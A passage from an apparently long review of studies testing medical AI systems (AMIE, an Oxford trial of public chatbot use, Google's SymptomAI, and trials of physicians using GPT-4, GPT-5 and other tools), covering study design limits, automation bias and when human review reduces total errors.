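The guideline scores are the least fair part of the comparison. Google wrote the disease-management scenarios around British guidelines, built AMIE to search and cite those guidelines, and then awarded marks for following them. The doctors came from India and Canada, where local practice may differ. They had access to the same documents, but a person cannot read six long guidelines during a chat. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that many of AMIE's gains were in the precision and completeness of its plans, and less clearly in their correctness. In general practice, following guidelines closely is usually good but sometimes wrong, for example when a frail patient already takes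 ten medicines. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that doctors wrote more practical and cheaper plans than AMIE in the earlier Boston clinic study, which involved real patients.

The studies used small samples of doctors. In the video study, ten GPs with an average of 4.5 years' experience after training each saw about ten patients. The statistical tests treated the 100 scenarios as the sample, so they measure the uncertainty in AMIE's performance relative to those ten GPs, but provide much less information about how it would compare with others. GPs' performance varied widely on the English cancer vignettes, so another group might have done noticeably better or worse.

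In the review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, one referee also questioned the doctors in the study after reading two sample cases. The referee wrote that one GP had jumped straight to rheumatoid arthritis without asking further questions, and that other physicians shared the concern. The GP in the second case seemed much more typical. The referee also tried AMIE and found it slow, with so many questions that it resembled "a medical student without diagnostic abilities". This was one person's experience, and the specialists who scored the transcripts without knowing their source disagreed. Still, an AI that asks everything may take more of the patient's time to collect the same facts as a GP who asks a few well-chosen questions, and an average score can hide that difference.

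### Tests by other groups

Google designed AMIE, ran the studies and chose how to score them. It has not released the model or its code, and Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre told the Science Media Centre that this makes independent evaluation impossible. MIRA, the hospital agent published in *Nature* on the same day, is open, but its patients were simulated by software rather than played by actors.

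Outside the AMIE project, *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) replaced the actors with 32 psychiatrists, who played the patients in first psychiatric assessments. Psychiatrists can improvise believable answers to unexpected questions, which scripted actors may find harder. The researchers randomised the order of the consultations and left at least 48 hours between paired ones. Another 15 psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them or how it had been trained. Psychiatry is a useful addition because GPs see many patients with mental health problems, and Google had not tested AMIE on these when the Boston clinic study began.

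Under pressure from the referees, Google agreed to release all 120 scenarios from the disease-management project, including the 20 it had used for development. Other groups could now repeat the examination with current models and with GPs they choose, who could follow their local guidelines.

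## Trials in which members of the public consult a chatbot

Unlike a patient actor, who learns a part before the consultation, someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home has to decide what to mention and then what to do about the reply. Researchers were slow to test either step. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found only four studies of how well language models identify where a person should seek care, and patients did not enter their own symptoms in any of them.

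Two large randomised studies published in 2026 tested chatbots with members of the public. A team at Oxford assigned participants invented illnesses and found that chatbots did not help them. Google asked participants about their real symptoms and found that a chatbot gives better answers when it leads the interview. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the Oxford team scored the participants' conclusions and Google scored the chatbot's.

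### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 British adults through an online panel between August and October 2024 and paid them £2.25 each. Participants worked through up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a cold and hay fever to pneumonia and a bleed around the brain. In one, the participant is a 20-year-old student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also described the person's daily life and medical history, much of it irrelevant, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

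Participants then chose which service they needed (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance) and named every medical condition they considered relevant to that choice.

Seven doctors, five of them GPs, supplied the reference standard. Three revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best disposition for each. The other four, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might describe, and the researchers combined their lists. Participants scored a point for naming any condition on the combined list.

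The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario and asked it the same two questions, to see how well it did without a person in between.

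| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

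On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models were much worse at naming conditions and somewhat worse at choosing dispositions.

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing the right level of care and was better at identifying conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a success rate of roughly 45%. It was also more likely to name a serious, red-flag condition. All four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

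The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed matched, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Disposition had to match the doctors' choice exactly, so a participant who chose the emergency department instead of an ambulance was marked wrong despite being in little danger. The share of participants who would have been safe is therefore higher than the 43% who chose correctly.

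The models themselves also recommended the wrong service more than four times in ten, even when given the whole case. Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham, quoted in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), suggests that models are trained mostly on textbooks and case reports and much less on the open-ended decisions that doctors learn to make through experience.

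### Where the information was lost

When given the full text, the models almost always named the right condition, but in conversations with participants they mentioned it only about two times in three. About half of the participants whose chatbot mentioned it left it out of their answers.

To find out why the models missed the correct answer, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the information needed for a correct answer. Seven of these participants added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine did not. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out where the pain was and how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

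The transcripts show that about half of the conversations began with incomplete information, whether or not they ended badly, and a doctor would expect that from most patients. This does not quite support The Star's report that about half of the mistakes came from user error. Bean told the newspaper that chatbots should ask follow-up questions instead of relying on people to write the perfect message.

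The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. Two others focused on a single term in the message that had little to do with the illness, "pre-eclampsia" in one case and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether stress could be the cause. Others corrected a model after it had misread their symptoms.

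Participants then had to choose among the conditions the model had suggested, which averaged 2.21 per conversation. Of these suggestions, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. People without medical training have little basis for choosing between migraine and meningitis unless the chatbot makes clear which one needs urgent care. Two participants seem to have relied on how human the chatbot appeared, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

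Although GPT-4o had not helped them, its users were more likely than the control group to say after the trial that they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. Satisfaction surveys of health chatbots may therefore be a poor measure of whether the advice improved anyone's decision.

Experts also find it hard to judge the quality of these conversations. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two experts rated the communication in 12 of the trial's longer transcripts. When one model failed to reply, one expert interpreted this as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

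#### Two accounts of one headache

In two of the transcripts, participants asked GPT-4o about the scenario of a student with a sudden headache. The scenario describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours.

One participant told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and over-the-counter painkillers. Another participant wrote that "the worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o named meningitis and brain haemorrhage as possibilities and told the participant to go to the emergency room or call the emergency services.

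Bean and colleagues present the pair as very similar messages that received opposite advice. A doctor would see an important difference, because a sudden, severe headache is the classic sign of this kind of bleed, and only the second participant mentioned the sudden start. The advice to the first participant was still dangerous, because a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. GPT-4o could also have asked how the pain started. The participant's instructions included the sudden start, so that one question would probably have revealed it.

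### Why exam questions and simulated patients did not predict this

Companies usually support claims about a model's medical ability with exam scores, so Bean and colleagues checked whether such scores would have predicted their result. They tested the models on 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a standard question set in the style of medical licensing exams. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the model did better on these questions than participants using it did on the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

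Like a vignette, an exam question supplies the relevant facts. It cannot test whether the model detects missing information or whether a worried person understands the reply.

The researchers then replaced the human participants with simulated patients, as other teams do to save money. GPT-4o, instructed to behave like someone without medical knowledge, consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated participants chose the right disposition in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the human scores.

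The simulated participants' scores were also a poor predictor of which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated participants scored 30 points higher on disposition, real ones scored only 6 to 10 points higher, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model. The simulated participants varied far less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten got the disposition right or all ten got it wrong. GPT-4o was in effect simulating the same patient ten times, one who reads the scenario carefully and describes it in the kind of language the chatbot learned from.

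MIRA's patients were simulated by software, as were those in Google's rerun of its disease-management study with newer models. Such tests may still rank systems correctly, but the Oxford results give little reason to expect the scores to hold with real people.

### Google's SymptomAI study

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) studied people who had real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, they offered a symptom chatbot to American users of Google's Fitbit fitness-tracking app. Participants were unpaid. Of about 40,000 people who enrolled, 13,917 completed at least one conversation. The app randomly assigned each of them to one of five agents, which all ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, fast model, and differed only in their instructions.

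| Agent | What its instructions required |
|---|---|
| Base | Reply as Gemini normally would to health questions, and list possible conditions |
| Fixed questions | Ask a set list of questions from a standard medical history, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse |
| Flexible questions | Cover the same topics in its own words and skip any that do not apply |
| Dynamic, live | Choose its own questions and show its current best guesses after every answer |
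| Dynamic, final | Choose its own questions and give a list of diagnoses only at the end |

The four question-asking agents could ask at most two questions per message and had about six turns before they had to give five possible diagnoses.

The reference standard was the diagnosis that participants said a clinician had given them. They could report it straight after the chat or, if they had not yet seen one, in a survey two weeks later. Usable diagnoses came from 1,228 of the 13,917 participants (9%).

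Three family physicians assessed 517 of these cases. For each case, two read the transcript without the AI's suggestions and each listed five possible diagnoses, without using a search engine or other electronic tool. The third ranked their lists and SymptomAI's without knowing who had written which, then saw the reported diagnosis and marked whether each list contained it. The physicians took turns in the third role.

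Breda and Sunshine (2026) report in Google's announcement of the study that SymptomAI's list ranked best in 53.3% of cases, compared with 33% expected by chance. It was also more likely to contain the reported diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 2.56. When only one of the two lists being compared contained that diagnosis, it was SymptomAI's about 72% of the time.

Across all 1,228 cases, the reported diagnosis was first on SymptomAI's list 43.2% of the time and among the first five 72.6% of the time. Another language model scored the lists, somewhat more generously than the physicians did. Top-five accuracy was highest for mental health problems (90%) and urinary and reproductive problems (86%). Leaving aside cancer, which had only five cases, it was lowest for hormonal and metabolic problems (60%) and digestive problems (61%). Gemini had reached 91.5% on short vignettes written to test symptom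 checkers, so here too real people's descriptions lowered the score.

#### What changed when the agent led the interview

Each of the four question-asking agents was significantly more accurate than the base agent. The two that followed a medical checklist included the reported diagnosis in 77.5% of cases and the two that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Breda and colleagues report an average gain of 27.57% over the base agent. This could mean percentage points or a relative increase, so the base agent's accuracy was probably between 47% and 59%.

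Two of the published transcripts show how the style of questioning matters. In one, a person typed only "Fatigue". The agent replied with four sets of questions at once, and the person answered only "Headache". After another long batch of questions, the person added that the fatigue had lasted about a year, and the agent gave a general list of causes and advised sleeping well and exercising. The person's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, an immune attack on the thyroid, and the physician who reviewed the transcript rated it poor. In the other, the agent asked a person with an urgent need to urinate only two or three questions at a time. The person answered nearly all of them, and the agent ranked a urinary tract infection first, which matched the reported diagnosis.

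Some of the gain may come from differences in list length. The question-asking agents had instructions to give exactly five diagnoses, while the base agent had only to provide a list, with no set length. A shorter list is less likely to include the right answer, so the base agent could have scored lower even where its assessment of the case was equally good.

#### How far to trust the accuracy figures

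SymptomAI's scores leave out many of the conversations most likely to fail. Before the evaluation, the researchers removed people who had typed fewer than ten words in total and used Gemini to discard conversations with too little information for any medical assessment. These exclusions are sensible for comparing the AI with doctors, but they leave out failures caused by people saying too little, which were a large part of the problem in the Oxford trial.

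Some participants also knew their diagnosis before they began. Breda and colleagues acknowledge that people with long-standing illnesses may have drawn on years of experience when describing their symptoms. Others may have misremembered what the clinician told them, or the clinician may have been wrong. The participants were mostly women (77% of those with a diagnosis) and all used Fitbit. To check whether the makeup of the sample mattered, the researchers gave Gemini written symptom surveys from 1,509 members of a general American panel, and its top-five accuracy was 77.7%. This result is only partly reassuring, because those people answered structured questions after receiving a diagnosis.

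The comparison with physicians was limited because the three family physicians read interviews conducted by the AI and could not ask further questions. AMIE was in a similar position when it received transcripts of GPs' consultations. SymptomAI beat the physicians most clearly on the cases where they felt unsure of their own lists of possible diagnoses. In an ordinary appointment, a GP who felt unsure would ask another question, examine the patient or look at the record.

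### How much could better questions recover?

The strongest objection to the Oxford trial is the age of its models. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were all available by the summer of 2024, and Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what newer models could do. OpenAI told The Star that it had retired the version of GPT-4o used in the trial and that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the old version asked. Breda and colleagues maintain that the major consumer chatbots still rely on users to volunteer information.

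A more capable model does not solve the problem by itself. When Breda and colleagues gave the SymptomAI transcripts to newer Gemini models, diagnostic accuracy improved only slightly, apparently because the old model had already found most of the useful information in them. The newer models might have conducted better interviews, but this exercise could not test that.

If better questioning led a chatbot to mention the right condition in 95% of conversations, as the Oxford models did with the full text, but half of the participants still left it out of their answers, about 47% would name it. That is roughly the same as the control group, who used a search engine and the NHS website. To do clearly better than a web search, a chatbot also has to get its conclusion across. Better questioning may help with this too, since it could leave one likely explanation instead of three vague ones, but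 SymptomAI did not test that. Physicians scored the AI's list, and nobody asked participants what they had understood from it.

An earlier trial isolates that last step. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 adults in Germany one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treating the problem themselves, then chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada. The researchers had entered the cases themselves, so participants could not leave out details. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice and went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT's advice.

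ChatGPT's advice in March 2024 may have been less accurate than Ada's, or people may have trusted it less. In interviews with 24 other people who used one of the two programs, some worried about where ChatGPT's information came from, while they trusted Ada for its medical knowledge base. Some complained that replies were generic or gave more information than they could use. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases correctly in an earlier test, so its users scored not far below the app itself.

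#### Acting out an illness

Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford, told The Star that people may ask about a made-up illness differently from one of their own. Someone who is paid £2.25 to imagine a headache is not in pain or afraid, and has little reason to keep asking questions. A real patient also knows things that a scenario leaves out, such as whether they have had a headache like this before.

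It is fair to object that participants were only imagining their illnesses, but the control group imagined the same illnesses and named more of the right conditions. Pretending would explain the chatbots' poor results only if it harms a conversation more than a search, which is possible because a chat needs a description and a search needs only a few words. The scenarios also helped participants in one way, since doctors had written down all the relevant symptoms. People with real symptoms leave things out too. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, found incomplete context and leading questions that can push a model to agree with the user.

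Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the Oxford trial, warned in a statement from Oxford's Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji discussed the trial together with the ChatGPT Health vignette study and advised patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. In the trial, people who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people who searched the web, and both groups were usually wrong. The trial therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Ranji's advice, that there is no reason to prefer a 2024 chatbot to the NHS website and some reason to prefer the website. It did not compare either with phoning a GP surgery.

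### Newer studies of people using symptom tools

Neither the Oxford trial nor SymptomAI followed people to see whether they went to the right place for care. Cotte and colleagues studied both what patients intended to do and the care they received after using an AI symptom checker, according to a summary by Cheng (2026) on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine. They found that patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. The result is encouraging but may not apply to general-purpose chatbots, which work differently from dedicated symptom checkers.

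*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a free public symptom checker, between January and August 2025. Users could choose a traditional questionnaire or a conversation with a language model, and many reported what they planned to do next. Because users chose the format, any difference between the two groups may come from differences in who chose each one.

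Google is now testing AI advice in the Fitbit app on how urgently people need care. A registry entry reproduced on the website Syfrah describes three groups, one using a baseline model and two using alternative models that advise on urgency and help people prepare for a visit. TrialX's *Generative AI Plan for Care Lab Study*, which appears to describe the same study, lists it as recruiting. Because every participant will get advice from an AI, the study may show which model advises best but not whether any of them is better than a search engine.

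## Experiments in which physicians work with AI advice

In the Oxford trial, members of the public did little better than chance at picking the right condition from a chatbot's suggestions. Doctors should do better, because they can check a suggestion against what they know. Researchers have tested this by comparing doctors who can consult an AI with doctors who cannot, and with the AI on its own. In most of these trials, doctors scored higher with the AI's help than without it, but still lower than the AI alone.

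### GPT-4 as an optional aid

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) found almost no benefit from giving physicians access to GPT-4. In late 2023, the trial randomly assigned 50 American physicians to solve written cases with or without ChatGPT running GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases, which were based on real patients and had never been published. For each case, the physician listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The markers did not know who had used GPT-4.

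Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, and the data were consistent with anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Its estimated lead over unaided physicians was 16 points, but this estimate is rough because it rests on three attempts at each of six cases.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians had not known how to use GPT-4 effectively. The researchers had refined their own prompt beforehand, whereas the physicians had no training in writing prompts. Fourteen of the 50 had used a language model at most once. The researchers proposed teaching doctors to write prompts or building ready-made ones into hospital software.

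Their next trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 physicians on treatment decisions. The scores given earlier for five treatment cases come from this trial. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, the physicians with GPT-4 nearly matched GPT-4 alone but took longer than those without it.

### Who gives an opinion first

Several of the same researchers then tried a tool designed for physicians and AI to work together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians the same six cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. GPT-4 and the physician each assessed the case, and GPT-4 then compared the two assessments, marked where they differed and commented on each diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned sessions so that 27 physicians read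 GPT-4's opinion before forming their own, and 43 wrote down their own answer first.

Physicians averaged 85% when they saw GPT-4's assessment before making their own, 82% when they saw it afterward and 75% with conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw GPT-4's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second.

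The 75% is the average for the answers the 43 physicians wrote before they saw GPT-4's opinion. No group reconsidered its answers without an AI, so some of these physicians' gain may come from looking at the case again. No group used ordinary ChatGPT either, so the evidence that the special design helped is a comparison with Goh and colleagues' trial a year earlier, when fewer physicians were used to chatbots.

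The marking also favours the model, because 15 of the 19 points for each case reward plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, which a language model can list at length. The other 4 reward the final diagnosis and next steps. However, when physicians saw GPT-4's advice after assessing a case themselves, their scores on those 4 points rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

Physicians' answers also influenced GPT-4. In a sample of 58 cases, it listed all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had read them, despite instructions to disregard them, and 3% of the time when it had not. An AI that has read the doctor's opinion is less likely to offer anything new. Software could avoid this by showing the AI only the case and comparing the two opinions afterwards.

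### Larger gains, and a product that only saved time

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the largest gain, from a trial in Pakistan in which 58 doctors took 20 hours of training in using language models. Those who could then consult GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for the others. Both groups had the training, so the trial cannot show that training made the difference. Part of the gain probably reflects the doctors' low unaided score, which left much more room for improvement than in the American trials. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. According to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial, doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases, which involved red flags and context that it seems to have missed.

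In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists in France, up to ten difficult kidney cases. Doctors in the AI group answered, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 without having to write a prompt, and could then change their answer. They had the right diagnosis among their first three in 57.5% of cases, against 37.2% in the other group, which had no resources to consult. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, and poor prompting cannot explain the gap between it and the doctors who saw its suggestions.

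Prof. Valmed, a language model for doctors, has had the CE mark since March 2025, which allows its maker to sell it for medical use in the European Union. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial in which 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three rare rheumatic diseases from published case reports. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 35.0% without it. They took an average of 94 seconds per case with it and 206 seconds without it.

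Prof. Valmed alone also scored 33.3%, so it could improve the physicians' accuracy only a little. After using it, their average self-rated confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. Saving nearly two minutes would matter in a short GP appointment, but an overconfident doctor may be slower to reconsider a diagnosis when the patient fails to improve.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 Spanish GPs held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. Software from the company Medsys AI listened and, in 140 of the consultations, displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The right diagnosis was among the GP's first three in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with this advice and 62.3% without it. Consultations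 with the advice took 35 seconds longer. One author works for Medsys AI. The GPs could not look anything up in either condition, so those without the advice had to rely on memory alone.

The table compares these trials. The American and Pakistani figures are scores on a marking scale, and the others are the share of cases in which the first three diagnoses included the right one.

| Doctors and cases | AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
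|---|---|---|---|---|
| American physicians, 2023 | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| American physicians, 2024–25, AI first | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| American physicians, 2024–25, AI second | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Doctors in Pakistan, trained in AI | GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Kidney cases | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Rheumatic diseases | Prof. Valmed | 39.2% | 49.2% | 47.6% |
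| Spanish GPs, simulated consultations | Medsys AI | 62.3% | 74.6% | no clear difference from GPs |

The 10-point gain with Prof. Valmed could easily be due to chance. Weaker doctors seem to benefit most. Everett and colleagues found that GPT-4 mainly removed the lowest scores. The Spanish GPs who did worst without the software gained about 35 points from it, while the best gained nothing.

The Spanish software also raised scores by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered them by 8 points on the easiest. The pattern is probably exaggerated, because the researchers ranked the 40 cases by how well unaided GPs had done on them, with only about three consultations per case. A case that three GPs happened to get wrong would count as hard, and scores on it would tend to rise on the next attempt even without the software.

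*RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, cites a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI were on average less accurate than the better of the two working alone. This shortfall occurred mainly where the AI was better than the people. In *RareLens* itself, the AI completed 21.3% of cases correctly, physicians with its help 10.0% and unaided physicians 0.8%. An exception was a trial by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, in which medical students who used a language model on rheumatology cases did better than the model alone, though they took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for students without it.

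#### Questions that generalists send to specialists

The cases most like a GP's work are in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a paper later expanded to include a randomised study with GPT-5.4. The cases are 100 real electronic messages in which doctors had asked a specialist for advice. In the study, 101 American generalists each wrote management plans for six patients, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm they would do.

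The generalists did better when AI was available, but still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. They exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with GPT-5.4 and often left out useful actions it had recommended. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the generalists had included those recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors and GPT-5.4. More than 80% of the AI systems' potentially severe errors were also omissions, so a doctor reviewing an AI's plan should check for missing items as well as incorrect ones.

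### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it by planting errors in the advice, so they know when a doctor should reject it.

The largest effect was found in an experiment on breast X-rays (mammograms). *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Few real products would be wrong 30% of the time, and doctors might learn to distrust one that was.

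Language models have a smaller measured effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan, again with 20 hours of AI training, could consult advice from GPT-4o on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still.

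Every doctor in that trial had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. An experiment with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is, because incorrect advice lowered their accuracy below what they managed unaided. Correct advice helped them greatly. The same review reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is hard to check. Both findings matter for GPs, who are non-specialists on most topics and have little time to check advice.

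The Spanish trial shows that counting how often GPs agree with wrong AI advice can overstate its influence. The software's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations in which GPs could see it, and the GP's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these (57%). In the other consultations, the software ran unseen, and GPs still matched its wrong suggestions in 19 of 47 cases (40%). Much of the agreement was therefore GPs and the software making the same mistake independently, and the remaining 17-point difference may be due to chance.

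Warnings can help physicians who use AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because other models may easily detect planted errors but share ChatGPT's natural errors on difficult cases.

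### Rejecting correct advice

Doctors also lose accuracy by ignoring correct AI advice, which was the more common mistake in the trials with strong models. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was right on 178 answers that the doctor initially got wrong. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This probably somewhat understates how often wrong advice misleads doctors, because the 69 appear to include answers on which GPT-5 agreed with the doctor.

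Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both how often physicians reject correct AI advice and how often they accept wrong advice. They built CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were initially wrong switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when CORA was right, and those who were initially right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when CORA was wrong.

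Physicians accepted correct advice from CORA 77% of the time when they thought at least one source supported its answer, and 34% of the time when they saw no support. They kept their own correct answer against wrong advice in 8 of 23 cases when they saw support and in 23 of 25 when they saw none. Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the quality of the citations, and a physician already persuaded by an answer may read its sources more generously. Still, a link to a guideline does not make an AI's answer safe if doctors accept a source that only seems to support it.

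Doctors may reject good advice partly because of how they use it. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with German GP trainees, found that they typically make their own diagnosis before consulting a language model. One trainee said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." This habit protects against automation bias, but it makes a doctor slower to give up a wrong first diagnosis.

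### When a reviewer lowers the total error

Suppose an AI assesses patients and a doctor must approve each decision. The AI errs in 5% of cases, and the doctor corrects 60% of those errors. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 errors and the doctor corrects 30, so 20 patients, or 2%, get a wrong decision.

The doctor will also sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. If this happens in 2% of the 950 correct cases, it adds 19 errors, for a total of 39. At 4%, it adds 38, for a total of 58, more than the 50 errors the AI would have made without review.

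Let a be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that the doctor replaces with wrong ones. The total error rate is a × (1 − c) + (1 − a) × w. Review lowers it only if

(1 − a) × w < a × c.

In other words, the doctor has to fix more decisions than they spoil. This is harder with a more accurate AI, which leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil. In the example, w has to stay below 3.2%, but if the AI erred in only 1% of cases and the doctor still caught 60% of the errors, w would have to stay below 0.6%.

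The dermatology physicians did not meet this condition. By the published counts, CORA got 644 of the 736 answers right and 92 wrong. The physicians' final answers were right on 31 of the 92 that CORA got wrong, but wrong on 67 of the 644 it got right. They made 128 errors in total, 36 more than if they had copied CORA every time. CORA was still a clear benefit compared with working unaided, because its advice led them to correct 110 of their own answers and change only 23 from right to wrong. An AI can therefore be worth giving to doctors even when they do no better with it than the AI does alone.

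Counting all errors equally can also undervalue a reviewer. If a doctor catches five missed emergencies but adds 50 needless referrals, the total number of errors rises by 45. The review is still well worth having if a missed emergency is 99 times as bad as a needless referral, as in the earlier triage example.

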